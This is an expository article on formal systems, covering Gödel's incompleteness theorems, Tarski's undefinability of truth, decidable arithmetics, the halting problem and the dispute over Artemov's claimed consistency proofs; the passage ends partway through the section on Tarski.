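# Gödel, Tarski and Chaitin: what the limits of formal systems do and do not mean for AI

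## What is a formal system, and what was it hoped to achieve?

Mathematical logic has three well-known families of theorems about the limits of formal systems. A formal system is a precise language with axioms and rules of inference, in which a proof is a finite text that a machine can check. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements, and that it cannot prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski showed that truth in arithmetic cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic. In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed that a system can prove only finitely many strings of symbols to be highly random. Philosophers and computer scientists have since used these theorems to argue that machines cannot match human mathematicians, that language models are bound to make things up, or that nobody can fully verify an AI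 system. But the theorems hold only under exact conditions, and much of the dispute is about whether a mind or an AI system meets them.

### A small system and its vocabulary

The simplest way to see what a formal system is (logicians also say *theory*) is to build one. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, presented a set of axioms for the addition of whole numbers, and Stansifer (1984), in *Presburger’s Article on Integer Arithmetic*, translates the full list. Three of its axioms are enough for a toy. The language has the symbols 0, 1, +, =, brackets, ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". In the axioms, a, b and c stand for any expression made of 0, 1 and +:

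- A1: a + 0 = a
- A2: a + b = b + a
- A3: (a = b) → ((a = c) → (b = c))

There is one rule of inference: from a sentence p and a sentence (p) → (q), infer q. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or comes from earlier lines by the rule. A theorem is the last line of some proof. Here is a proof of 1 = 0 + 1:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | A1, with 1 for a |
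| 2 | (1 + 0 = 1) → ((1 + 0 = 0 + 1) → (1 = 0 + 1)) | A3, with 1 + 0 for a, 1 for b, 0 + 1 for c |
| 3 | (1 + 0 = 0 + 1) → (1 = 0 + 1) | the rule, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 1 + 0 = 0 + 1 | A2, with 1 for a, 0 for b |
| 5 | 1 = 0 + 1 | the rule, from lines 4 and 3 |

Nobody needs to know what a number is to check this. It is enough to compare shapes.

The later theorems depend on a handful of terms, and the toy illustrates all of them.

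- A theory is *effectively axiomatised* when a program can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom. The toy's axioms are really patterns with infinitely many instances, but matching a sentence against a pattern is mechanical. A program can then check any proof, and it can list every theorem by going through all finite texts in order of length and keeping the ones that are proofs.
- A theory is *consistent* when it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The toy is consistent for a rather cheap reason: no axiom contains ¬, and the rule only passes on part of an earlier line, so no theorem contains ¬ either.
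- A theory is *sound* when all its theorems are true. This is stronger than consistency. If one adds 1 = 0 to the toy as a fourth axiom, the result still proves no negations and so is still consistent, but it now has a false theorem.
- A theory is *complete* when it proves or refutes every sentence of its language (to refute a sentence is to prove its negation).
- A sentence is *independent* of a theory when the theory does neither. The original toy does not prove 1 = 0, which is false, and does not prove ¬(1 = 0), which contains ¬. So 1 = 0 is independent and the toy is incomplete.

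That kind of incompleteness is easy to mend: add ¬(1 = 0) as an axiom and the gap closes. Any theory with an axiom missing has gaps of this sort. What makes Gödel's result remarkable is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, no effectively axiomatised extension of the theories he dealt with is complete, unless it is inconsistent. (An inconsistent theory is complete in a useless way, since in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.)

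Two real theories come up constantly. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is a *first-order* theory, which means that its quantifiers ("for all x", written ∀x, and "there is an x", written ∃x) range over numbers and not over sets of numbers. A few axioms fix how addition and multiplication work, for example x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Then comes induction:

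φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x + 1)] → ∀x φ(x)

PA has one such axiom for every formula φ of the language, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still recognise each of them. *ZFC*, the standard axiom system for set theory, is far stronger. Mathematicians can carry out almost all ordinary mathematics in it, including arithmetic, once they define the numbers as particular sets.

The word "complete" has a second meaning, and Gödel proved a famous theorem about each. In his 1929 dissertation he proved the *completeness theorem* for first-order logic, which is about the rules of logic rather than any particular theory. A formula is *valid* if it is true in every interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) gives the theorem as the claim that every valid formula is provable. It follows that any statement true in every interpretation where a set of axioms is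 true can be proved from those axioms.

This is consistent with incompleteness. If the toy system is given the full rules of first-order logic, it can prove neither 1 = 0 nor its negation. In a world with a single object, which both "0" and "1" name, all three axioms are true and so is 1 = 0. Among the integers, the axioms are true but 1 = 0 is false. Neither the sentence nor its negation therefore follows from the axioms, and a correct logic proves only what follows. Similarly, any sentence independent of PA is true in some interpretations that make PA's axioms true and false in others. The unintended interpretations contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number.

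### Hilbert's programme

In the early 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed using formal systems to put mathematics beyond doubt. Set theory had produced paradoxes, and critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl objected to reasoning that treats infinite totalities as finished objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, Hilbert responded with a plan to write all of mathematics as a formal system and then prove that no derivation in it ends in a contradiction. The system could include reasoning about infinite totalities, because the proof of its consistency would deal only with finite strings of symbols.

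That proof had to use *finitary* methods, which even the critics accepted. Hilbert's basic examples were strings of strokes. Anyone can see that 11 followed by 111 is the same string as 111 followed by 11. General claims are allowed if they give a method for verifying any given case. The consistency of a system is such a claim, since it means that whichever list of formulas someone produces, that list is not a derivation of a contradiction. The argument above that no theorem of the toy system contains ¬ is finitary in this sense.

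Proving consistency is much harder for ordinary arithmetic, because its proofs use quantifiers over all numbers. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach, 2026) describes the strategy, the *epsilon substitution method*, as eliminating those quantifiers from formal proofs. Roughly, one takes an alleged proof of 0 = 1 and looks for particular numbers to replace each "there is an x", so that every axiom used in the proof becomes a correct calculation. If the search always succeeds, the last line must also be a correct calculation. But 0 = 1 is incorrect, so no such proof can exist.

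Every account of the programme includes proving consistency by finitary means, but accounts differ on what else it included. Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic* adds completeness and a method for settling any given mathematical statement in finitely many steps, and Hilbert did assume in 1928 that PA and other standard theories were complete. That same year he mistakenly told a congress in Bologna that his collaborators Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had already proved the consistency of number theory. By the time von Neumann found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure, Gödel's theorems had shown that a proof of the intended kind was impossible, at least if PA can formalise all finitary reasoning. Hilbert never defined "finitary" exactly, which left that condition open to some argument, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports near-universal agreement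 since about 1934 that the methods his school had accepted before Gödel can be formalised in PA. Gerhard Gentzen did prove PA consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that PA itself cannot justify, along an ordering longer than that of the natural numbers.

### Theories that are complete and decidable

Hilbert's hopes were not foolish. For some theories everything he wanted is true.

Call a theory *decidable* when a single program can tell, for any sentence of the language, whether it is a theorem. A complete and effectively axiomatised theory is always decidable, and the reason is short. To settle a sentence A, list the theorems one by one and wait. By completeness either A or ¬A turns up eventually. (The procedure may be hopelessly slow, but it always ends.)

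Presburger's full theory is complete. It covers whole numbers with addition but no multiplication of one variable by another. Chistikov (2026), in *Three views on Presburger arithmetic*, gives a typical sentence of the language:

∀x ∃y ∃z ((x = 2y) ∨ (x = 2z + 1))

In words, every number is even or odd. (Here 2y abbreviates y + y.) Presburger's method was *quantifier elimination*, which replaces each part of the form "there is a y such that …" with an equivalent condition without the y. "There is a y with x = 2y" becomes "x leaves remainder 0 on division by 2", and "there is a z with x = 2z + 1" becomes "x leaves remainder 1". Working outwards in this way removes every variable and leaves only a calculation. Martin Davis programmed the procedure in 1954 on a computer with 1,024 words of memory, in what Stansifer thinks was probably the earliest theorem-proving program. Software verifiers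 still use descendants of it. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that the time any decision procedure for this arithmetic needs on the worst sentences grows doubly exponentially with their length.

According to Haase, Hilbert saw Presburger's result as a first step towards completing his programme. But the language of Presburger's theory can express very little. Every set of natural numbers that its formulas can define eventually follows a repeating pattern. The primes never do, so the language has no formula for "x is prime". Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that the theory of multiplication without addition is also complete, so incompleteness arises only when the two operations are combined.

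However, Tarski found a complete and decidable theory that has both addition and multiplication, the first-order theory of the *real* numbers. *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* (Tarski 1998, a reprint of work from 1948) defines a *decision method* as one that always settles in a finite number of steps whether a given sentence belongs to the class in question. It gives such a method for every sentence about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and order. The method again uses quantifier elimination. A familiar example from school is that "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent, over the reals, to b² − 4c ≥ 0. Tarski's method also covers Euclidean geometry, through coordinates.

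The theory of the reals is easier than that of the whole numbers, even though the reals contain them, because its language cannot single the whole numbers out. Any formula in it with one free variable describes finitely many points and intervals, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points. Gödel's argument applies only to a theory that has addition and multiplication *of whole numbers*, or some way to imitate them.

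Effective axiomatisation matters just as much. The theory that takes every true sentence about the natural numbers as an axiom, called *true arithmetic*, is sound, and it is complete because every sentence or its negation is true. In *Decidable Theories*, Haase (2019) makes the same observation about any single mathematical structure. But true arithmetic is not useful as a formal system, because a proof in it may cite any true sentence as an axiom, and no program can reliably check whether the cited sentence is true.

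### Coding sentences and proofs as numbers

Hilbert wanted to use elementary arithmetic to reason about proofs. Gödel discovered that this reasoning can be done within arithmetic itself, because sentences and proofs can be encoded as numbers.

For the toy system one digit per symbol is enough:

| Symbol | 0 | 1 | + | = | ( | ) | → | ¬ | new line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
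| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The theorem 1 = 0 + 1 becomes 24132. The five-line proof becomes a single 65-digit number that starts with 231429, which encodes the first line and a line break, and ends with 924132. A richer language only needs more digits per symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the choice of code hardly matters, provided that a program can convert expressions to numbers and back.

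Proofs can now be checked by arithmetic. If p has code m and q has code n, the code of (p) → (q) is the digit 5 followed by m, 675, n and 6. Writing m in front of a number n that has k digits gives m × 10ᵏ + n, so "line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2" becomes an equation between numbers. Using a little number theory to handle powers and sequences, we can write a formula Prf(x, y), with only addition, multiplication and logic, that is true exactly when x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y. For any two particular numbers, PA proves Prf or its negation, whichever is true.

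"The sentence with code y is provable" is then written ∃x Prf(x, y). The consistency of a theory T also becomes an arithmetical sentence, Con(T), which means that no number x is the code of a proof in T of 0 = 1. In the toy's code, 0 = 1 has the number 142, so Con(toy) is ¬∃x Prf(x, 142).

### Algorithms and the halting problem

An algorithm is a finite set of instructions that someone can carry out step by step, without judgement or luck. Proving that *no* algorithm can do a certain job requires a more precise definition. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave one by describing an imaginary machine that has finitely many internal conditions and reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Alonzo Church and Gödel had their own definitions, which turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. The *Church–Turing thesis* is the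 claim that these definitions capture everything a mechanical method can do. An algorithm can equally be defined as a program in any ordinary programming language, given unlimited memory.

Turing also coded machines as numbers. His machine that prints alternating 0s and 1s forever becomes a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. A program can therefore take another program, or even itself, as input.

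The *halting problem* asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. No program answers this correctly in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual argument:

1. Suppose that some program H always gives the right answer.
2. Use H to write a new program q. Given a program p as input, q asks H whether p halts when p itself is the input. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If it is no, q stops at once.
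3. Run q on q. By construction it halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H does not exist.

The argument leaves plenty of room to analyse particular programs. It excludes a single method that works for all of them.

Textbooks usually credit Turing with this proof, but his paper never mentions halting. He meant his machines to run for ever, and he proved it undecidable whether a machine keeps printing digits without end. Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar argument to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" to Martin Davis in 1958, though they still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit. Boyer and Moore (1982) got a computer program to verify a proof of the theorem after suggesting definitions and intermediate lemmas to it. They believed this was the first time a machine had checked that a problem is not solvable by machine.

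A program can list every case in which a program halts on a given input. It runs every program on every input in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and writes down each one that stops. No program can list all the cases that run forever, because anyone with both lists could solve the halting problem by waiting to see which list each case appears on. A program can also list the theorems of an effectively axiomatised theory, but this doesn't guarantee that a program can decide whether a given sentence is on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this gap between listing and deciding as, at a very abstract level, the essence of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

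## What did Gödel prove, and how does the proof work?

Gödel's 1931 paper dealt with one particular system, a variant of the one in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and with certain extensions of it. The general versions had to wait until Turing and others had defined what an algorithm is. In modern form the two theorems are:

- *First incompleteness theorem.* If T is consistent, is effectively axiomatised and contains a small theory of arithmetic called Q, then some sentence of T's language is independent of T.
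- *Second incompleteness theorem.* If T is consistent, is effectively axiomatised and contains slightly more arithmetic than Q, then T does not prove Con(T). (Con(T) has to use a formula for provability that meets some conditions, given below.)

Every hypothesis is necessary. Presburger arithmetic, which lacks multiplication, is complete. True arithmetic is complete but not effectively axiomatised. An inconsistent theory T proves everything, including Con(T). But T need not be a theory of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is enough if Q can be translated into T's language so that Q's theorems become theorems of T. ZFC and every other standard set theory meet this condition.

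### What weak arithmetic always proves

Raphael Robinson's theory Q has seven axioms. Write x′ for the number after x, so that 2 is 0″:

1. x′ ≠ 0
2. x′ = y′ → x = y
3. x ≠ 0 → ∃y (x = y′)
4. x + 0 = x
5. x + y′ = (x + y)′
6. x × 0 = 0
7. x × y′ = (x × y) + x

Q has no induction, so it cannot even prove that 0 + x = x for every x. (If we add two objects a and b to the natural numbers, each its own successor, we can set 0 + a = b without breaking any axiom.) But Q does prove 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on, each by a short calculation.

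This pattern is general. Q proves every true statement that a finite computation can confirm:

- If an equation between particular numbers is true, the axioms for + and × let Q work out both sides and prove it. If it is false, Q proves its negation.
- "For every x below 100" is just a hundred cases.
- If "there is an x such that A(x)" is true and A is checkable in this way, then some number n makes A(n) true. Q proves A(n) by calculation, and "there is an x such that A(x)" follows by logic.

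Logicians call a sentence Σ₁ ("sigma-one") if it consists of existential quantifiers followed by a condition that a finite calculation can check. "This program halts on this input" is Σ₁ because it means that some number x encodes a complete, finite run of the program. "T proves A" is Σ₁ because it means that some number x encodes a proof of A in T. Q proves every true Σ₁ sentence. This property is called *Σ₁-completeness*, and every theory containing Q has it too.

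The negation of a Σ₁ sentence has the form "for all x, …" and is called Π₁ ("pi-one"). "This program never halts" and Con(T) are examples. A finite computation can refute such a sentence by finding a counterexample, but it cannot confirm one. Incompleteness arises from this asymmetry. If a theory containing Q does not refute a Π₁ sentence, the sentence must be true, because a false one would have a counterexample that the theory could verify, and the theory would then refute the sentence. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π₁ sentence, so a proof that PA cannot settle it would also prove the conjecture.

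### The diagonal lemma

Gödel needed a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability. Write ⌜A⌝ for the code number of A. The *diagonal lemma* provides such sentences for any property at all: for every formula A(x) with one free variable, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

This looks circular, since D has to contain its own code number, which would seem to be longer than D itself. The way out is for D to contain a *recipe* for the number. The same trick works in English:

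Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction itself, although it nowhere quotes itself in full.

In arithmetic, let d be the function that takes the code of a formula B(x) and returns the code of the sentence obtained by putting B's own code number in place of x. This is a mechanical operation on texts, so arithmetic can express it. Now let B(x) be the formula A(d(x)), let b be its code, and let D be B(b). Written out, D is A(d(b)). But d(b) is, by the definition of d, the code of B(b), which is D. T can carry out this calculation, so it proves that D is equivalent to A(⌜D⌝). (The language has no symbol for d, so strictly B(x) has to be "there is a y that is the result of d on x, and A(y)".)

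The lemma gives only an equivalence that T can prove, so the two sides agree in truth value but need not have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises some caution about the common description of D as a sentence that ascribes the property A to itself.

### The first theorem, and Rosser's improvement

Let Prov(y) be the formula ∃x Prf(x, y) from the previous section, with Prf now for proofs in T. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not provable", gives the *Gödel sentence* G, for which T proves

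G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)

Suppose T proves G. Then some number encodes a proof of G, and by Σ₁-completeness T proves Prov(⌜G⌝). But T also proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), which follows from G and the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

Therefore, if T is consistent, G is true, because G is equivalent to "no number encodes a proof of G" and no number does.

Consistency alone does not prevent T from refuting G. Suppose T proves ¬G. Then it also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), the statement that some number encodes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no such number exists, and T can prove this for each number separately: 0 does not encode a proof of G, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. This is very strange, but it is not a contradiction, because no single proof in T can use infinitely many of these facts.

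So Gödel added an assumption, *ω-consistency*, which excludes theories that prove "there is an x with A(x)" while also proving ¬A(0), ¬A(1), ¬A(2) and so on for every number. A weaker assumption, *1-consistency*, is enough. It amounts to T proving no false Σ₁ sentences. If T is 1-consistent, it does not refute G, and G is independent.

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser got rid of the extra assumption by changing the sentence. Call a proof of A *unanticipated* if no proof of ¬A has a smaller code number. Rosser's sentence R is equivalent, provably in T, to "R has no unanticipated proof". Plain consistency is now enough in both directions:

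- Suppose T proves R, by a proof with code n. Since T is consistent, none of the finitely many numbers below n encodes a proof of ¬R. T can check them all, so it proves that R has an unanticipated proof. That is equivalent to ¬R, so T is inconsistent after all.
- Suppose T proves ¬R, by a proof with code m. Since T is consistent, no number up to m encodes a proof of R, and T can check this too. Any proof of R would therefore have a code above m, and the proof of ¬R would anticipate it. So T proves that R has no unanticipated proof, which is equivalent to R, and again T is inconsistent.

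The trouble with G was an endless search that T could not complete. Rosser's definition cuts the search off at a known number.

### A shorter proof from the halting problem

The first theorem also has a proof that does not use the diagonal lemma. Suppose that T contains Q, proves no false Σ₁ sentences and is complete. Then for any program p, T proves either "p halts when given p as input" or its negation, and we can list T's theorems until one of the two appears. If it is "p halts", it is true by assumption. If it is "p does not halt", it is also true, because otherwise T would also prove that p halts, by Σ₁-completeness. This procedure would decide whether any given program halts on itself, which the previous section showed is impossible, so T is incomplete.

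The unprovable sentence is easy to find. Let q be a program that takes a program p as input, searches the theorems of T for "p does not halt on input p", and stops if it finds that sentence. If q halted on input q, T would prove that q does not halt on input q. By Σ₁-completeness, T would also prove that q does halt, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, q runs forever on input q, and T cannot prove that it does. The sentence "q does not halt on input q" is Gödel's sentence in the form of a program, since q halts on input q exactly if T proves that it doesn't.

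Rosser's version uses a program r that takes a program p as input and searches for either a proof or a refutation, in T, of "p outputs 1 on input p". If r finds a proof first, it outputs 0, and if it finds a refutation first, it outputs 1. If r found either one when run on itself, its output would contradict what T had proved. T could also prove the actual output by calculation, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore neither proves nor refutes that r outputs 1 on input r.

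### The second theorem

The second theorem follows from the first half of the argument about G, which shows that if T is consistent, T does not prove G. That argument is itself elementary reasoning about numbers. If T can carry it out, T proves Con(T) → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), and hence Con(T) → G. A consistent T therefore cannot prove Con(T), because it would then also prove G.

The work lies in checking that T really can carry out the argument. Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, for PA, in a book with Hilbert. Martin Löb later reduced what he needed to three *derivability conditions*, which Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, writes out in full. With □A as short for Prov(⌜A⌝), they are:

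- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 is a case of Σ₁-completeness. D2 corresponds to the rule that infers q from p and p → q. D3 is the hard one, because T itself has to prove that it satisfies D1, which takes some induction. Q is too weak for the standard proof, but PA is more than strong enough. The proof requires something like *primitive recursive arithmetic*, a theory with induction only for formulas without quantifiers.

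The derivation is then short:

1. T proves G → ¬□G, by the choice of G.
2. So T proves □(G → ¬□G), by D1, and □G → □¬□G, by D2.
3. T also proves □G → □□G, by D3.
4. Given □G, then, T can prove both □□G and □¬□G. Together these yield □(0 = 1), by D1 and D2.
5. So T proves □G → □(0 = 1). Reversed, this is Con(T) → ¬□G, and therefore Con(T) → G.

The converse, G → Con(T), is easier, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including G. So T proves that G and Con(T) are equivalent. (Robert Jeroslow showed in 1973 that one of the conditions is dispensable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to be D2, and Grobner takes it to be D3.)

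The conditions exclude formulas that would make consistency trivial to prove. Grobner gives the crudest example, which defines "provable*" as "provable and not the sentence 0 = 1". If T is consistent, this holds of exactly the same sentences as "provable", but T immediately proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*. Rosser's unanticipated proofs have the same effect. T proves ¬(0 = 1) and also proves that no number smaller than the code of that proof encodes a proof of 0 = 1, so it proves that 0 = 1 has no unanticipated proof. Neither formula satisfies all three conditions. The second theorem is thus about sentences that *express* consistency in a suitable sense, whereas the first depends only on which sentences a formula is true of. One recent attempt to get around the second theorem, described at the end of this section, depends on what counts as expressing consistency.

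### What does not follow

Unprovability is always relative to a theory, though people sometimes take the first theorem to show that some truths cannot be proved at all. T + G, the theory with G as a new axiom, proves G in one line, but the theorem guarantees that T + G has a Gödel sentence of its own. The same is true of PA + Con(PA), of that theory plus its own consistency sentence, and even of the union of all the theories in this infinite sequence. Relative unprovability is still serious for ZFC, because proving a truth that ZFC cannot prove would require axioms beyond those that mathematicians ordinarily use.

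A theory can also remain consistent after a false axiom is added. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent too. The extended theory proves the false Σ₁ sentence that PA contains a proof of 0 = 1. It also refutes its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel needed his extra assumption, ω-consistency, to rule out such refutations.

The argument shows that G is true *if T is consistent*, and T proves that conditional too. If T is inconsistent, G is false. Someone who asserts the Gödel sentence of a theory therefore needs a reason to think the theory is consistent, and Gödel's proof does not supply one.

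The second theorem isn't in itself a reason to doubt PA or ZFC. A proof of Con(T) inside T would give little reassurance, because an inconsistent T proves every sentence, including Con(T). The theorem damaged Hilbert's programme because no weaker theory contained in PA can prove Con(PA) either.

A system's consistency can often be proved from other assumptions. ZFC proves Con(PA) quite easily, by constructing the set of natural numbers and showing that PA's axioms are true of it, but this proof assumes far more than PA does. Gentzen's 1936 proof assumes much less, and uses only one principle that PA cannot prove.

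Gentzen used an ordering of expressions such as ω² + ω·3 + 5. The ordering treats them as polynomials in which ω is enormous, so ω² is above ω·1000, and ω is above every ordinary number. Exponents may also be such expressions, as in ω^(ω² + 1) + ω. The expressions represent the *ordinals* below a limit called ε₀ ("epsilon-nought"). There are infinitely many ordinals below ω, but every descending sequence is finite. For example, the first step down from ω must go to a particular number, say 7,000, and after that at most 7,000 steps remain.

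Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in a version of PA and described a procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA had such a proof, repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so PA is consistent. Every step is finitary except the claim that descending sequences end. Gentzen also showed that PA proves the corresponding induction principle up to each particular ordinal below ε₀ (recounted in Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs*, 2025). PA cannot prove it for all of them at once, since it would then prove Con(PA). Whether Gentzen's consistency proof should raise someone's confidence in PA depends on whether they find the claim about descending sequences clearer than PA's own induction axioms. The proof at least does not assume a theory that includes PA,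 because it does not need induction for formulas with quantifiers.

Some theories are weak enough to prove their own consistency. The logician Dan Willard constructed a series of them from the 1990s onwards, with subtraction and division as the basic operations instead of addition and multiplication. These theories can express "x times y is z", but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. The usual proof of the second theorem needs numbers large enough to encode longer and longer texts, and these theories cannot prove that such numbers exist. Willard showed that a theory of this sort can prove that no contradiction is provable in certain restricted proof systems. If the theory also does not prove that every two numbers have a sum, it can prove the same for ordinary proof systems. It does so using a self-referential axiom, which states that the whole system, including that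 axiom, is consistent. The difficult part is showing that adding the axiom does not introduce a contradiction. Because the theory assumes its own consistency, its proof offers little independent evidence of that consistency. Willard's theories are interesting because they show how much arithmetic the second theorem needs.

### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA) but denies that this makes the consistency of PA unprovable in PA. Artemov (2019), in *The Provability of Consistency*, first made the case, and Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, gives a slimmer version that connects it with Hilbert's work on consistency proofs. Artemov reads consistency as an infinite list of sentences, a *scheme*:

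0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1; 1 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1; 2 does not; …

If PA is consistent, it proves each sentence on the list, because a finite calculation can verify each one. Artemov agrees that this is not enough on its own. He also requires a *selector proof*, which consists of a computable function s and a single proof in PA that, for every x, s(x) encodes a PA-proof of "x does not encode a proof of 0 = 1".

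His function takes any proof D in PA and constructs a proof in PA that 0 = 1 is not among D's lines. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but PA does have a truth formula for sentences up to any fixed complexity. The function uses one that covers every line of D. PA proves that every line of D is true in this restricted sense and that 0 = 1 is not, so 0 = 1 is not one of the lines. The construction is mechanical, and PA proves that it always works.

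This does not contradict Gödel. More complex proofs require more complex truth formulas, so the individual arguments never combine into a proof of the single sentence Con(PA). Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, notes that the arguments cannot all rely on the same finite set of PA's axioms, because otherwise PA would prove Con(PA). He also concludes that a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI is gone.

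Nobody in the debate seems to dispute the mathematics. The objections are to calling the result a proof of consistency.

The philosopher Riki Heck pointed out on a logicians' mailing list in April 2019 that a similar-sounding result is far too easy to prove. A theory weaker than PA proves that every theory T containing Q proves every sentence in T's own consistency scheme. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything. If T is consistent, no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and T can confirm this for each number by calculation. The result therefore holds even for PA + 0 = 1, which is inconsistent. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Artemov (2019) called this a misunderstanding, since his paper had rejected that notion and proposed a different one. Heck answered in the same thread that Artemov's actual proof was just an informal version of the same thing.

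Artemov now explicitly discusses a trivial selector of this kind. Given a number that does encode a proof of 0 = 1, it uses the contradiction to prove that the number does not encode one. He grants that this proves the scheme but not that it proves consistency, which in his view requires an informal argument showing why a given proof contains no contradiction. One objection is that this brings in an informal judgement. Artemov replies that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem depends on one too, since somebody has to judge that Con(T), and not Rosser's variant, expresses consistency. His reply seems fair, though limited.

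But Artemov's preferred selector does not separate good theories from bad ones either. His construction applies to every theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA, whether or not the theory is consistent. It applies to PA + ¬Con(PA), which also proves the sentence that expresses its own inconsistency. It even applies to PA + 0 = 1, where it takes an actual proof of 0 = 1 and returns a formal proof that it is not a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov holds that the informal argument fails when the theory is inconsistent, but then we must already have reason to trust the theory to know that the argument has not failed.

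Gadsby presents a theorem, traced to Aleksandar Ignjatović, that makes this point precise. If a selector proof only has to meet the bare definition, a theory T has one for the consistency of a theory W exactly when a weak base theory proves Con(T) → Con(W). When W is T, this becomes Con(T) → Con(T), which is trivial. The theorem also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had found independently. Selector proofs are therefore useful for showing that one theory is consistent if another is, and logicians have used them for that.

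The other half of Artemov's case is that Con(PA) is too strong. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that "for all x" in PA also ranges over the infinitely large "numbers" of PA's unintended interpretations. In some of those interpretations, an infinite "number" satisfies the formula for being a proof of 0 = 1, which makes Con(PA) false there even though the "number" encodes no real proof. This is correct, but every universal sentence in PA also ranges over infinite "numbers" in these interpretations. Mathematicians still read such sentences as claims about ordinary numbers, and on that reading Con(PA) is true exactly if PA is consistent. Also, when Artemov writes "every sentence in the scheme is true" as one sentence of PA, that sentence is provably equivalent to Con(PA).

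Grobner, who extends the construction to ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), presents it as a refinement of Gödel's theorem rather than a challenge to it. On this view, T can prove that a single procedure produces a proof for every case, which is more than proving each case separately but less than proving Con(T). T still cannot pass from "for every x, T proves that x is not a proof of 0 = 1" to "for every x, x is not a proof of 0 = 1", because that step assumes that what T proves about such calculations is correct, which is equivalent to Con(T). Artemov himself writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts T.

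## Why can arithmetic not define its own truth?

The formula Prov(x) picks out the sentences that a theory proves. Arithmetic has no formula that picks out the sentences that are true. Tarski published this theorem in the 1930s, as part of a larger attempt to work out what a definition of truth has to achieve. He wanted, as Tarski explained in *Truth and Proof*, to make the classical conception of truth, which goes back to Aristotle, more precise. His test of a definition, *Convention T*, is that it must imply every sentence of the form

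"S" is true if and only if S

For example, "7 is prime" is true if and only if 7 is prime. The left side mentions a sentence and the right side uses it. Any one of these equivalences is trivial, and the difficulty is to find a single definition that yields them all. In arithmetic, where sentences have code numbers, this means finding a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence S,

True(⌜S⌝) ↔ S

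### The liar sentence

Tarski's theorem has two common versions:

- If a theory T is consistent and contains Q, then no formula True(x) in T's language lets T prove True(⌜S⌝) ↔ S for every sentence S of that language.
- No formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic.

To prove the first, suppose there is such a formula. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence L for which T proves

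L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝)

By assumption T also proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Together these yield True(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), so T is inconsistent.

L is the formal counterpart of the liar, "This sentence is not true". The liar is a paradox in English because English has the word "true" and we seem able to form the sentence. In arithmetic, L completes a proof by contradiction that the formula True(x) does not exist, so L does not exist either. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) also obtains Tarski's theorem as a corollary of the diagonal lemma.

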